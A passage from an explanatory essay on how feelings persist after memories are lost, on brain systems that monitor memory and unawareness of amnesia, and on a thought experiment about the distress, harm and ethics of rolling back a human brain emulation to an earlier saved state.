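The memory tests may have caused some of the sadness that participants later reported. In the music study, participants heard 15 short clips a few minutes after the sad music and said which they recognised. Five clips were from songs they had just heard, and five were from other songs on their own sad list. They then rated their sadness again. The picture test in the 2010 study presumably included images from the films. Patients who had forgotten a film or song might therefore have responded to part of it a second time. A stricter experiment would test memory only after the last mood rating, or give the memory test to only half of the patients.

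A further concern is that asking people four times how sad they are draws their attention to the feeling and may prolong it. They may also infer that the researcher expects them to be sad. Healthy people can remember their earlier ratings and try to be consistent, but someone like Am1 probably can't, so her later answers are in one respect more convincing than a healthy person's. Researchers could check the effect of the questions by asking some patients only once, at the end.

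The ratings also stop after about half an hour, so nobody knows how long the feelings lasted. Stanciu also tested 32 healthy people over a week and found that they retained the pleasant or unpleasant tone of a story better than its particular emotion. He concluded that they had to actively recall the story to feel the emotion again. If this is also true of people with amnesia, the experiments can't explain months of depression in a patient who keeps forgetting its cause, unless something repeatedly triggers the feeling.

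### What starts a feeling and what keeps it going

The patients knew what they were watching when their sadness began. Am1 could follow a sad scene while it was on the screen and became sad because she understood it, but she later lost the memory. The experiments therefore show that people can go on feeling distress after they have forgotten its cause. They don't show that distress can begin without an understanding of its cause, although pain or a sudden noise can upset someone who has no idea what caused it.

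The films also weren't about the patients' own memory loss, although the scenes of dementia might have reminded some of them of it, so the experiments don't show whether anyone can grieve over amnesia without ever realising they have it. They do suggest that realising it briefly could upset someone for much longer. If a doctor tells a woman that her memory has failed and she forgets this within two minutes, she may still be sad when her family arrives 20 minutes later. Her sadness lasts because forgetting the conversation doesn't return her brain to its earlier state, whereas rolling back an emulation might restore its earlier mood along with its earlier memories.

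Feelings that outlast memory can make distress look independent of insight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whenever a man realises his memory has failed, he forgets this after one minute but stays sad for 30 minutes. If a researcher asks about his memory at a random moment while he is sad, there is a 29 in 30 chance that he has already forgotten the realisation. The researcher would then record distress without insight, although insight had started the episode.

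Some of Clive Wearing's distress may have lingered after he forgot its cause, if he did briefly understand that his former life was over. Brief insight into memory loss is less likely to explain the anxiety of people with transient global amnesia, who don't seem to identify the problem as memory loss even for a moment. But their fear could still outlast each moment when they notice that something is wrong.

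Good moods can also outlast the memory of what caused them. Feinstein suggested that a visit or phone call might leave a patient happier even after they had forgotten it, and that neglect by nursing home staff might leave them sad and lonely. Pleasant walks and conversations may have improved Wearing's mood in his new home in the same way.

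## Brain systems that monitor memory

People with amnesia who realise that their memory has failed may feel distress that outlasts the realisation, but some judge their own memory much better than others do. In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome with other amnesic patients. Fleming and Dolan (2012) report in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that the Korsakoff patients were worse at predicting which answers they would recognise, although the two groups were equally good at recognising correct answers. Poor memory alone therefore can't explain the difference. The Korsakoff patients probably had additional brain damage that affected how they monitored their memory.

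### Feeling-of-knowing tests

Most people have failed to recall a name while feeling sure they would recognise it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, to test how reliable this feeling is. When participants couldn't recall an answer, they predicted fairly accurately whether they would later recognise it.

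Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021), in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used a version with newly learned words. Participants studied 20 pairs of loosely related words for five seconds each. They then saw the first word of each pair, tried to recall the second, and predicted, yes or no, whether they would recognise it later. Finally, they tried to pick each missing word from a list of five. The researchers analysed only the predictions about words that participants could not recall at all.

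A prediction can turn out in four ways. The person says yes and recognises the word (a), says yes and misses it (b), says no but recognises it (c), or says no and misses it (d). Bastin and colleagues summarise the results with the Hamann coefficient:

H = [(a + d) − (b + c)] ÷ (a + b + c + d)

The score runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1, when every prediction is right, and is 0 when half are right. The three people in this table are invented, and none of them could recall any of the 20 words.

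| Invented case | Yes, recognised (a) | Yes, missed (b) | No, recognised (c) | No, missed (d) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Henry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Irene | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Grace made 15 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones, so her score is (15 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Irene gets the same score by saying yes to everything, because she has a good memory and recognises most of the words. She has not shown that she can tell which words she will recognise and which she won't. To check for this ability, it is useful to compare how often a person recognises the words they expected to recognise with how often they recognise the others. Grace recognised 80% of her "yes" words and only 30% of her "no" words, whereas Henry recognised half of each.

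People with better memories can therefore score higher without monitoring their memory any better, so it matters that Shimamura and Squire compared patients who were equally good at recognition.

A feeling of knowing helps people distinguish something they have forgotten from something they never knew. A man who can't say what he had for lunch should be alarmed, because he must have known it, but he needn't worry if he can't name the capital of Mongolia, which he may never have learned. E.P. remarked that people sometimes asked him things he didn't know, and he spoke as if he had never known them. He may have lacked the feeling of knowing, but nobody reports testing him for it.

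### Evidence from brain damage

Korsakoff's syndrome can severely shrink the orbitofrontal cortex, but it also shrinks the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, so the comparison with other amnesic patients doesn't show which damage impaired the predictions. People with frontal lobe damage but no amnesia provide better evidence. Fleming and Dolan report that these patients also judge their memory inaccurately. Frontal damage can evidently impair monitoring even when memory is fairly good, and it seems to impair it most when memory is also poor.

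Schnyer and colleagues found that patients with inaccurate feelings of knowing shared an area of damage in the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These patients also had worse memories, but that did not fully explain their poor predictions. They could still judge how likely an answer was to be right after giving it. Patients with damage to the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex also had inaccurate feelings of knowing but could judge their answers, and they recognised as many items as the healthy controls.

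Pannu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which patients who were poor at judging answers they had already given mostly had damage on the outer side of the frontal lobes. Fleming and Dolan therefore suggest that people rely on the inner surface of the frontal lobes to predict whether they will remember something, and on the outer side to judge an answer afterwards. The ventromedial region is strongly connected to the memory structures of the inner temporal lobes and helps people imagine the future, which would suit it to making predictions.

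None of this shows that frontal patients are unaware of their memory problems. A person might be bad at predicting which words she will recognise and still know that her memory is poor, because she remembers a doctor telling her.

### Evidence from brain stimulation

Strokes and tumours rarely damage only one brain region, so researchers have also tried to disrupt monitoring temporarily. The clearest result comes from macaques that Miyamoto and colleagues trained to judge how confident they were in their memories. The researchers used brain imaging to find a prefrontal region that was active during these judgements. According to their summary, reproduced in Bownds (2017), inactivating the region impaired the monkeys' confidence judgements but not their memory.

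Results in people are mixed. Fleming and Dolan describe an experiment in which Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. Participants' performance on a visual task did not change, but they became worse at judging whether their answers were right. This is good causal evidence about monitoring, but it concerns vision rather than memory.

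In *Hemisphere‐specific effects of prefrontal theta‐burst stimulation on visual recognition memory accuracy*, Carbajal, O'Neil and colleagues (2019) gave 12 people magnetic stimulation over the left prefrontal cortex, the right prefrontal cortex or a sham location on three separate days. Imperio and Chua (2024), in *Lack of effects of online HD-tDCS over the left or right DLPFC*, report that feelings of knowing in that study were more accurate after stimulation on the right than on the left. In their own experiment, they applied a weak electric current over the left or right prefrontal cortex of 36 people who were trying to remember which famous name went with which proverb. The current had no significant effect on memory or feelings of knowing on either side. In earlier experiments, the same kind of current over the left side had made people's feelings of knowing about general knowledge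 more accurate. The current may have been too weak, so the new result doesn't show that the region is unnecessary.

Besides the frontal lobes, memory monitoring involves the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. *How Can Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Be Used to Modulate Episodic Memory?* describes an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which participants played an adventure video game and later took a test of their memory for the order of events. After stimulation of the precuneus, people were less confident in their answers but just as accurate. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) reports that the precuneus became more active when people judged their memory but not when they judged what they had seen. The paper suggests that this may explain why, in one group of patients, frontal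 damage impaired judgements about perception but not about memory.

*Thinking about thinking*, a 2018 analysis that pooled 30 imaging studies of metamemory, found activity well beyond the frontal lobes. It identified six areas, including the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the insula on both sides, and the parahippocampal gyri, which lie next to the hippocampus. Damage to any of several areas could therefore disturb a person's judgement of their own memory.

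### Scans of unaware patients

Feeling-of-knowing tests measure how well people monitor single memories. To find out why some patients don't know they have a memory disorder, researchers have scanned the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease and compared the scans with ratings of their awareness. In 1993 Reed and colleagues used interviews to class 57 patients as having full, shallow or no awareness. Patients with no awareness had less blood flow in the right dorsolateral frontal lobe than those with full awareness.

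Hallam, Chan and colleagues reviewed this study and 31 later ones in *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* (2020). Forty-two brain regions were linked with poor awareness in at least one study, but only eight were linked with it in at least two studies of brain structure and at least two of brain activity. The regions linked most often were the inferior frontal gyrus (on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe), the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial temporal lobe (which contains the hippocampus). The others were three more frontal areas, the insula and the posterior cingulate cortex (towards the back of the brain's inner surface).

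The list is tentative. The 32 studies used 17 different measures of awareness or metamemory. Eight of the 14 structural studies examined only regions chosen in advance, so regions that many teams chose had more chances to appear in the results. Of the nine structural studies that measured unawareness of illness, three found no significant region and two did not report structural results. Patients also tend to lose both brain tissue and awareness as the disease advances, so a shrunken region may partly reflect how ill someone is.

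Several of the eight regions belong to the default mode network, a set of connected regions that people use when they think about themselves, recall their past or imagine their future. Hallam and colleagues describe a study of 23 patients by Perrotin and colleagues, who used two kinds of scan. With both, they linked poorer awareness to the orbitofrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, and with one, they also linked it to the medial temporal lobe. Perrotin and colleagues interpret unawareness as a disconnection between the brain's memory network and the regions people use to think about themselves. Antoine and colleagues similarly found that less aware patients had weaker connections between the posterior cingulate and the temporal lobes.

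Disconnection is an appealing explanation because it does not require either network to fail completely. A woman could briefly remember that she had burned the dinner again and could also describe what sort of person she is, but the memory would not change how she describes herself.

However, some evidence doesn't fit a simple loss of function. Tagai and colleagues found more blood flow in the posterior cingulate of less aware patients. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia*, a 2022 study of early Alzheimer's disease, linked poorer awareness with stronger involvement of the right anterior cingulate in the front part of the default mode network, but found no significant link with the back part. Some regions may work harder as others fail, but this explanation could fit almost any result.

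Unawareness of memory loss may also occur without visible brain damage. *Functional connectivity underlying cognitive and psychiatric symptoms in post-COVID-19 syndrome* (2022) compared patients who were aware of their memory problems after COVID-19 with patients who weren't. The two groups' structural scans did not differ, but the unaware patients had weaker connections between the left lateral prefrontal cortex and several other areas, and between the right precuneus and the cerebellum. This fits a disconnection, but scans taken at one time can't show whether the weaker connections caused the unawareness.

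### People who later developed dementia

Bastin and colleagues tested how 44 people with mild memory impairment monitored single memories and what they knew about their own memory in general. They followed the group for up to four years, during which 23 people developed Alzheimer's dementia and 21 did not. The figures below come from the word-pair test at the start of the study.

| Average result | Later developed dementia (23) | Did not (21) | Healthy controls (28) |
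|---|---|---|---|
| Words recognised, out of 20 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| Hamann coefficient | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Recognised after predicting "yes" | 52% | 67% | 74% |
| Recognised after predicting "no" | 49% | 62% | 66% |

The three groups' Hamann coefficients did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), although Bastin and colleagues emphasise that only the people who later developed dementia predicted no better than chance. One group can score significantly above zero and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The clearer finding is that when people who later developed dementia predicted that they would recognise a word, they were wrong more often than controls, though not significantly more often than patients who remained stable.

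Even this may reflect their memory more than their monitoring. The controls recognised 74% of the words they expected to recognise and 66% of those they didn't expect to, a gap of eight points. The gap was five points in the stable patients and three in those who later developed dementia. No group was good at predicting which words they would recognise. Like Irene, the controls probably owed much of their higher coefficient to recognising most of the words.

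The future dementia patients also did no worse than the others at predicting which answers to general-knowledge questions they would recognise. Any trouble they had with monitoring was limited to memories of recent events.

The questionnaire results were much stronger. Each participant and a relative answered 13 questions about the participant's everyday memory. People who later developed dementia overrated their memory significantly more than both other groups, and 18 of the 23 were more than two standard deviations above the controls' average for overrating. However, those 18 did no worse on the feeling-of-knowing test than the other five, and the two measures were uncorrelated. The groups are small, but the result suggests that someone can have an outdated view of their memory without being unusually bad at monitoring it.

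When Bastin and colleagues searched the whole brain in the scans, they found no region significantly related to either measure, and they found links only within regions chosen in advance. Among people who later developed dementia, those who overrated their memory more had less grey matter in the left inferior prefrontal cortex. This region helps people choose between competing pieces of knowledge, so Bastin and colleagues speculate that patients can no longer suppress an old belief that their memory is good.

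The study provides little evidence about mood because its text and table disagree. According to the text, the people who later developed dementia had the highest depression scores, but in the table their scores are the lowest.

### Two routes to unawareness

The psychologists Robin Morris and Daniel Mograbi developed a model that explains how someone can notice memory failures without learning from them. According to Bastin and colleagues' description of the model, when a person forgets something, information about the failure enters short-term memory. A comparison process checks it against the person's stored knowledge of themselves, such as "I have a good memory". If the two don't match, the person becomes aware of the failure and updates the stored knowledge.

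The process can break down at the comparison, so that a person forgets an appointment but doesn't register anything unusual. Morris and Mograbi call this executive anosognosia. In what they call mnemonic anosognosia, the comparison works and the person notices the failure, but their stored self-knowledge never changes. Their old self-image then persists, as Lenzoni and colleagues suggest happens in Alzheimer's disease.

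Researchers can distinguish a failed comparison process from an inability to update self-image by asking patients about their memory immediately after a memory failure and again an hour later. In the first case, patients will say both times that their memory is fine. In the second, they will admit the problem at first and deny it later. Patients in the Alzheimer's experiment that Lenzoni and colleagues describe showed the second pattern. Transient global amnesia also seems to leave monitoring intact, since patients can tell during an attack which of their answers are reliable.

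*Anosognosia in Dementia*, a 2022 study of blood flow, associates a failure to notice memory problems with the medial prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate, and a failure to update one's self-image with the medial temporal lobe. E.P., who had no working hippocampus, presumably couldn't update his self-image. Many people with Korsakoff's syndrome may have both problems, because they monitor their memory poorly and also forget what they notice.

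The model seems to imply that anyone with severe anterograde amnesia should be permanently unaware of it, but A.B. and R knew their memory was poor. They may have learned this slowly, as J.C. did, in which case insight may depend partly on how long a patient has had amnesia.

Stored beliefs about memory can also be too pessimistic. *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms*, published in September 2026, points out that people can judge their answers accurately on a single task and still hold badly distorted long-term beliefs about their memory. People with functional cognitive disorder may notice each success yet still believe their memory is failing. For them, updating the belief would probably be a relief.

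The two routes should have different effects on distress. A patient who never notices a lapse won't be alarmed by it, while one who notices but can't update his self-image may be alarmed again and again because he still believes his memory is good. Both could deny having a memory problem on a questionnaire and be counted as unaware. Studies that combine them may therefore find only a weak link between awareness and distress, even if noticing a failure is often upsetting.

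Noticing a memory failure doesn't always cause alarm. E.P. noticed individual failures but remained cheerful. To be alarmed, a person must also interpret the failure as a sign that something is wrong, and care about it.

### The anterior cingulate and distress

The anterior cingulate cortex may affect both noticing a memory failure and caring about it. It becomes more active when two responses compete, for example when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. Fleming and Dolan describe a widely held theory that it then recruits the lateral prefrontal cortex, which makes the person more careful. A man who confidently began to name his doctor and then realised he had the wrong name would presumably rely on some of the same brain systems.

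But the brain can detect a problem that the person cannot report. Skilled typists slow down slightly after a mistake even when they don't know they made one, and they accept blame for errors that an experimenter secretly adds to the screen. One patient with a large left prefrontal lesion adjusted normally to difficult items in a colour-naming task but could not report any change in effort. His brain still produced the usual electrical response to conflict, which the researchers attributed to his intact right anterior cingulate. Fleming and Dolan suggest that the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex turns such signals into something a person can report.

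People can also feel the effects of a conflict without knowing what caused it. This might help explain why patients with transient global amnesia sense that something is wrong but can't say what. Their brains may register a mismatch with what they expect, and they may feel uneasy before they can identify the problem, though nobody has tested this directly.

If damage to the anterior cingulate weakens error detection and motivation, it could make a patient both unaware and apathetic, as Gallingani and colleagues suggest. The best available evidence that the two occur together comes from a study by Amanzio and colleagues. Hallam and colleagues report that less aware patients in that study had less activity in the right anterior cingulate during a task, and Gallingani and colleagues report that unaware patients were more apathetic and disinhibited. These two reviews appear to describe the same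 group, although one counts 28 patients and the other 29. Activity was also lower in several other regions, so the cingulate may not be responsible for either symptom.

Cingulate damage could make unawareness seem to protect patients from distress when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 160 patients have this damage. Of these, three-quarters are unaware of their amnesia and three-quarters are calm. Of the other 80, a quarter are unaware and a quarter are calm. Within each group, aware and unaware patients are equally likely to be calm. But when the groups are combined, 50 of the 80 unaware patients are calm, compared with 30 of the 80 aware patients.

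| Invented group | Unaware patients who are calm | Aware patients who are calm |
|---|---|---|
| With cingulate damage | 45 of 60 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Without cingulate damage | 5 of 20 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 80 (63%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |

In this example, awareness doesn't affect how calm anyone is. A researcher who ignored the damage would still conclude that unawareness keeps people calm. Comparing patients with similar damage would reveal the mistake, but most studies of awareness and mood don't include brain scans.

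In the Rome study of brain injury, apathy probably didn't explain the unaware patients' better mood. Damage that impairs monitoring doesn't always blunt emotion. In Feinstein's thesis, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage took unusually long to recover from upsetting films. Damage to this region can also make feelings of knowing less accurate, so a patient might be slow both to recognise a memory failure and to recover from the distress it causes.

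R is an important test of the theory because his infection destroyed much of the anterior cingulate and insula on both sides. He still knew he had a bad memory, so this knowledge evidently doesn't require an intact anterior cingulate. The damage may have reduced his concern more than his knowledge, but he had lost too much other tissue to attribute this to the cingulate alone.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by studying patients with smaller cingulate lesions and normal memory, measuring how well they notice their mistakes, how much the mistakes bother them, and how they react to unrelated bad news.

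## An emulation restored to an earlier saved state

Brain damage that destroys a patient's memories can also change their mood or impair their ability to monitor their own memory. This makes it hard to tell how much of a patient's distress or calm comes from what they know about their memory loss. Restoring an emulation to an earlier state would remove memories without damaging anything, so in principle it is a simpler case. But no emulation of a human brain exists, so any conclusion about one rests on analogy with patients and on assumptions about how emulations would work.

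*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by reproducing, at a chosen level of detail, the internal processes that cause them. A language model trained on a woman's diary is only a simulation. It might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up.

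Researchers are nowhere near emulating a person. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a new project will collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and use them to train an AI model of the brain. These scans can't pick out single neurons, so the model probably won't be an emulation in the strict sense.

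Even work on emulating flies is at an early stage. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the company's virtual fly "still very much a work-in-progress". The underlying brain model lacks learning and hormonal states, according to Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI*, so it has no new memories for a rollback to erase.

### From Monday to Friday

Suppose operators save the complete state of an emulation called Julia at nine on Monday morning, then let her run until five on Friday afternoon. On Tuesday she makes friends with Martin. On Wednesday she hears that her mother's medical test, which she had been dreading, was clear. On Friday the operators replace her current state with Monday's. The example assumes that Julia is conscious. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, makes the same assumption in a thought experiment about emulations, but warns that consciousness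 might depend on what a brain is made of.

What Julia can know, and when, depends on what people tell her and what she sees around her.

| Version | What the restored Julia can know | Distress that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells her, and everything fits Monday | Nothing about the rollback | None about the rollback |
| Nobody tells her, but clocks and messages disagree with her memory | That something is wrong, once she notices, and perhaps why | Perplexity and alarm, then possibly grief or anger |
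| The operators tell her afterwards | What happened, from then on | Shock, grief, worry about what she did |
| The operators tell her beforehand | Only what she already knew at Monday's save | Dread before the rollback, and uncertainty afterwards if she remembers the warning |

In the first version, the operators would have to reset the clocks and hold back messages, and Martin would have to pretend he had never met her. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that often rolls back its emulation, Emma, because she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

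Julia could not discover the rollback by monitoring her own memory, so she would need evidence from outside her mind. A feeling of knowing may depend on some trace of the forgotten memory, and a rollback leaves no trace of the lost week. If someone asked Julia what she had for lunch on Wednesday, she would think that Wednesday hadn't happened yet, rather than feel that she had forgotten. She would also be sure that she had never met Martin, though she would be right that she had no memory of him.

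In the second version she has that evidence. She remembers sitting down on Monday morning, but the clock shows Friday afternoon. She can't conclude much from the clock alone, because the operators might have paused her for four days, in which case she has lost nothing. A message from Martin thanking her for Tuesday is better evidence, because it implies that she was active then, though she might still suspect that he had met another copy of her.

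Clive Wearing faced similar evidence in his own handwriting and insisted that he had been unconscious. Julia could keep the clock and the message in mind long enough to compare them, look for more records and work out what had happened. Until then she might be perplexed and frightened, as people are during an attack of transient global amnesia, and might suspect a hoax or a fault in the computer.

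Her alarm would also depend on what she was used to. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, the philosopher Anders Sandberg discussed whether emulations should have a right to run in real time. If operators often paused emulations or ran them slowly, an unexpected date might not alarm Julia.

In the third version, the operators tell Julia on Friday evening. She remembers what they say, so they need to tell her only once. She can ask questions, read her messages and arrange to meet Martin again. She might still wonder how she behaved during the missing days, as people do after transient global amnesia. She could also adapt over the following months, much as Angie built a new life while knowing she had amnesia.

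Another rollback to Monday would undo this progress. If the operators restored her ten times and told her each time, the news would be new to her every time. They could avoid this by making a new save after she had come to terms with the news and restoring her from that one in future.

Whether Julia remembers a warning after the rollback depends on whether the operators give it before or after Monday's save. If they tell her on Thursday, she loses the knowledge along with the rest of the week, and the restored Julia is as ignorant as in the first version. If they tell her on Sunday, she still knows after the rollback, but on Monday morning she can't tell from memory alone whether the week is about to happen or has already happened and been erased. She could have this worry even on the original Monday, before any rollback.

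### Why no feeling carries over

In the Iowa film experiments, patients stayed sad after they had forgotten the films. A complete rollback would prevent this. If Julia was frightened on Friday afternoon, the restored Julia would not be, unless she had also been frightened on Monday morning. The reasoning fits in one line:

later feelings = f(Monday's saved state, what happens after the rollback)

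Here f stands for whatever processes in the emulation produce feelings. The lost week doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect Julia only by changing what happens to her afterwards, for example through Martin's message. This would be true even if some of her brain processes were random, as long as the random events after the rollback didn't depend on the lost week.

The rollback also leaves Julia's reasoning and monitoring as they were on Monday, which rules out explanations such as amygdala damage and apathy that complicate studies of patients. If Julia is calm when nobody tells her about the loss and distressed when somebody does, brain damage cannot explain the difference, because she starts from the same state both times. That result would strengthen the case that distress about memory loss depends on noticing it or being told.

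However, the argument shows what follows from the assumptions and adds no new observations. It also can't be applied directly to patients, whose feelings can outlast the events that caused them.

An emulation's mood may not go back along with its memory. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains in the hope of reviving them. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer to a question about memory, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. Mood probably also depends on hormones and on chemical signals called neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models largely omit neuromodulation.

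An operator might therefore save everything needed to restore Julia's memories but not everything needed to restore her mood. Suppose a separate program simulates her body, including her stress hormones, and the operators roll back only her brain. The stress hormones from Friday would then act on her brain as it was on Monday, and she might feel tense without knowing why.

Deleting selected memories could have a similar effect. In Bradley and Saad's example, the company uses memory erasure on Emma as well as rollbacks. If it removed her memory of a bereavement but left the rest of her brain alone, some of the sadness might remain.

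### Distress that doesn't depend on being told

Even a complete rollback could upset Julia without her suspecting anything. On Monday she was dreading her mother's test result, and by Friday she was relieved. Restoring Monday's save brings the dread back, and she has to wait for the news again. If her husband had died the day before the save, she would lose whatever adjustment she had made during the week and return to the first day of her grief.

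The lost week could also affect how other people treat her. When she fails to recognise Martin, who doesn't know about the rollback, he might be hurt and become cold towards her. His coldness would upset her, but she wouldn't connect it to her memory. Korsakoff patients who are angry about restrictions but don't know why they need them are in a similar position. So Julia has to notice or hear about the rollback to be distressed *about* it, but it can cause her other distress without her knowing.

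A false report of a restoration tests the narrower claim. Suppose the operators paused Julia from Monday to Friday, and a faulty message tells her that they restored her to an earlier saved state. She has lost no memories, but she might grieve for a week she believes she lived through and forgot. Her distress would come from a false belief about memory loss, as may happen in people with functional cognitive disorder.

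If the operators restored Julia every Friday and gave her exactly the same inputs, she could live through the same week repeatedly. In Kent's similar thought experiment, an emulated life runs on an isolated computer with any random inputs fixed in advance, so each run is identical. He asks whether N identical lives are worth N times as much as one, or only as much as one. The same question arises about suffering. If Julia spends two days dreading her mother's result and lives through the week ten times, the total is 20 days of dread if each run counts separately, or two if an exact repetition adds nothing.

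An emulation's dread wouldn't weaken from one run to the next, because a complete rollback would undo unconscious learning as well as conscious memories. Wearing, by contrast, seems to have adapted a little without consciously remembering his earlier distress.

### Dread before the rollback

If the operators tell Julia at noon on Thursday what they will do at five on Friday, she has 29 hours to dread it. This distress depends on knowing about a loss that hasn't happened yet. None of the patients could have had it in the same form, because nobody could tell E.P. or K.C. in advance which memories he was about to lose. A person with early Alzheimer's disease who fears getting worse is perhaps the closest comparison, although that decline is gradual and has no fixed date.

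The rollback erases the dread along with everything else from the week. If a researcher interviewed only the restored Julia, she would report no dread, just as she would if nobody had warned her. But she did live through those 29 hours, and they were no less unpleasant because she later forgot them. Wearing's description of his illness as painless was unreliable for the same reason. To measure the distress, the researcher would need to interview Julia before the rollback or keep a record of how she felt.

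Julia could also leave a record herself by writing a letter on Thursday night to the restored Julia, who will wake up believing it is Monday. If the operators deliver it, the restored Julia will learn that she was frightened, and she may be upset on behalf of someone whose fear she can't remember.

### What she thinks she has lost

Two emulations could receive the same news and react very differently. One may think she has lost four days of memories, which is unpleasant but no worse than the memory loss many people have after a concussion. Another may think that the woman who existed on Friday has died and that she is a replacement.

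In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines someone who makes a backup of themselves before a dangerous mountain climb. If the climb ends in disaster, the backup continues "as if you'd never left", a prospect that reassures the climber. Aaronson also asks whether it would be murder, suicide or neither if the climber came home safely, found the backups a nuisance and destroyed them. He thinks such questions would have practical consequences if the technology existed.

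The climber might also feel less reassured while falling. The backup will carry on, but it won't remember the fall, and the person on the mountain still has to go through it.

More information may not settle the disagreement. McKenzie and colleagues found that respondents were divided on whether emulating a preserved brain could genuinely revive the person. Most had been involved in the field for at least ten years, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the split. The survey asked about revival after preservation, not rollback, but someone who doubts that an emulation of her brain would be her might also doubt that a restored copy would be.

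Kent says identity may be nothing more than psychological continuity, meaning that a person's later thoughts are closely connected to their earlier ones. On this view, Friday's Julia is less connected to the restored Julia than to the person she would have become on Saturday, because the restored Julia shares everything with her up to Monday but has none of her thoughts from the rest of the week. Kent also thinks future discoveries might give people a reason to define identity differently, much as the discovery of DNA changed how people think about fatherhood.

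What happened during the week matters too. Julia may care little about losing four days of filing but a great deal about losing her first conversations with Martin. Until she learns what happened, she can only guess how much she should mind.

### Distress and harm

If Julia never finds out about the rollback, she will never be distressed about it, but it may still have harmed her. A man whose brother secretly spends his inheritance is poorer whether or not he discovers it. Julia has lost a friendship and anything she learned that week. Some people think only experiences can be good or bad for a person, so they would deny that these losses harm her. Even they would have to count her second wait for her mother's result as a harm, along with the loss of any pleasure she would have had from knowing Martin.

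One common view is that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good things that would have followed. A rollback also deprives Julia of some things, although she can make friends with Martin again. On this view, how much the rollback harms her depends on what she would have done with the memories, and not knowing about the loss doesn't reduce the harm.

Being upset is not proof of harm, either. If Julia had gone through something terrible on Thursday, losing the memory might spare her years of suffering, but she might still be angry to discover that someone had removed it without asking. Bradley and Saad also assume that someone can be wronged without being harmed, for example by an undue risk that happens not to cause any damage. If the operators use a procedure that has a one in ten chance of corrupting Julia's mind, and it happens to work, they have still treated her badly, even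 though she is neither distressed nor damaged.

### Deletion, deception and consent

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveys the ethical problems of emulating animals and people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he explains that death is usually bad partly because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup would go on having experiences, losing only the memories formed since the backup. Sandberg calls such events "partial deaths" and says they seem less bad than ordinary death.

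Bradley and Saad describe in more detail what could go wrong. In their story, set in 2080, a company builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and trains her to be safe and useful. When she makes an undesirable choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also erases her memory regularly when she behaves well, so that she has no chance to form subversive plans. At one stage she experiences about ten million years in less than two calendar years. Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that developers would have to avoid or justify, including destruction, suffering and deception. They don't predict that a typical emulation would be treated this way.

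Their charge of wrongful destruction doesn't apply neatly to Julia. They accept that a person may survive having their memory erased, and they direct the charge at the company's practice of deleting whole copies of Emma. The operators might describe Julia's rollback either as erasing four and a half days of her memory or as deleting Friday's Julia and starting up an older copy. The emulation running on Friday evening is the same in both cases. Inspecting the computer therefore won't settle whether anyone has died, because that depends on what makes someone the same person.

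Saving Friday's state before restoring Monday's would make the loss reversible. A stored state that isn't running presumably feels nothing, so keeping it needn't cause distress. But Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. The company would have to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody destroyed them. The two also argue that backups could reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation. This objection is stronger if the operators run the backups than if they merely store them.

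The first version of Julia's week causes the least distress about the rollback but requires the most deception. The operators have to control everything she could use to find out the date, and Martin has to lie to her. Bradley and Saad argue that deceiving Emma on a large scale wrongs her, especially because it isn't mainly for her benefit. A deception meant to spare Julia pain would be easier to defend than one meant to make her work harder, but it would still prevent her from deciding for herself what to do about the missing week.

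Consent might justify some rollbacks. Sandberg considers an emulation that volunteers for a very painful or lethal experiment, on the understanding that operators will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. He leaves open whether this would be moral. Current rules on self-experimentation forbid some activities whatever the volunteer wants, but he points out that views about acceptable suffering and risk have changed. He also told Live Science that an emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's. If so, deleting the copy would prevent lasting distress but wouldn't undo the pain it had already felt.

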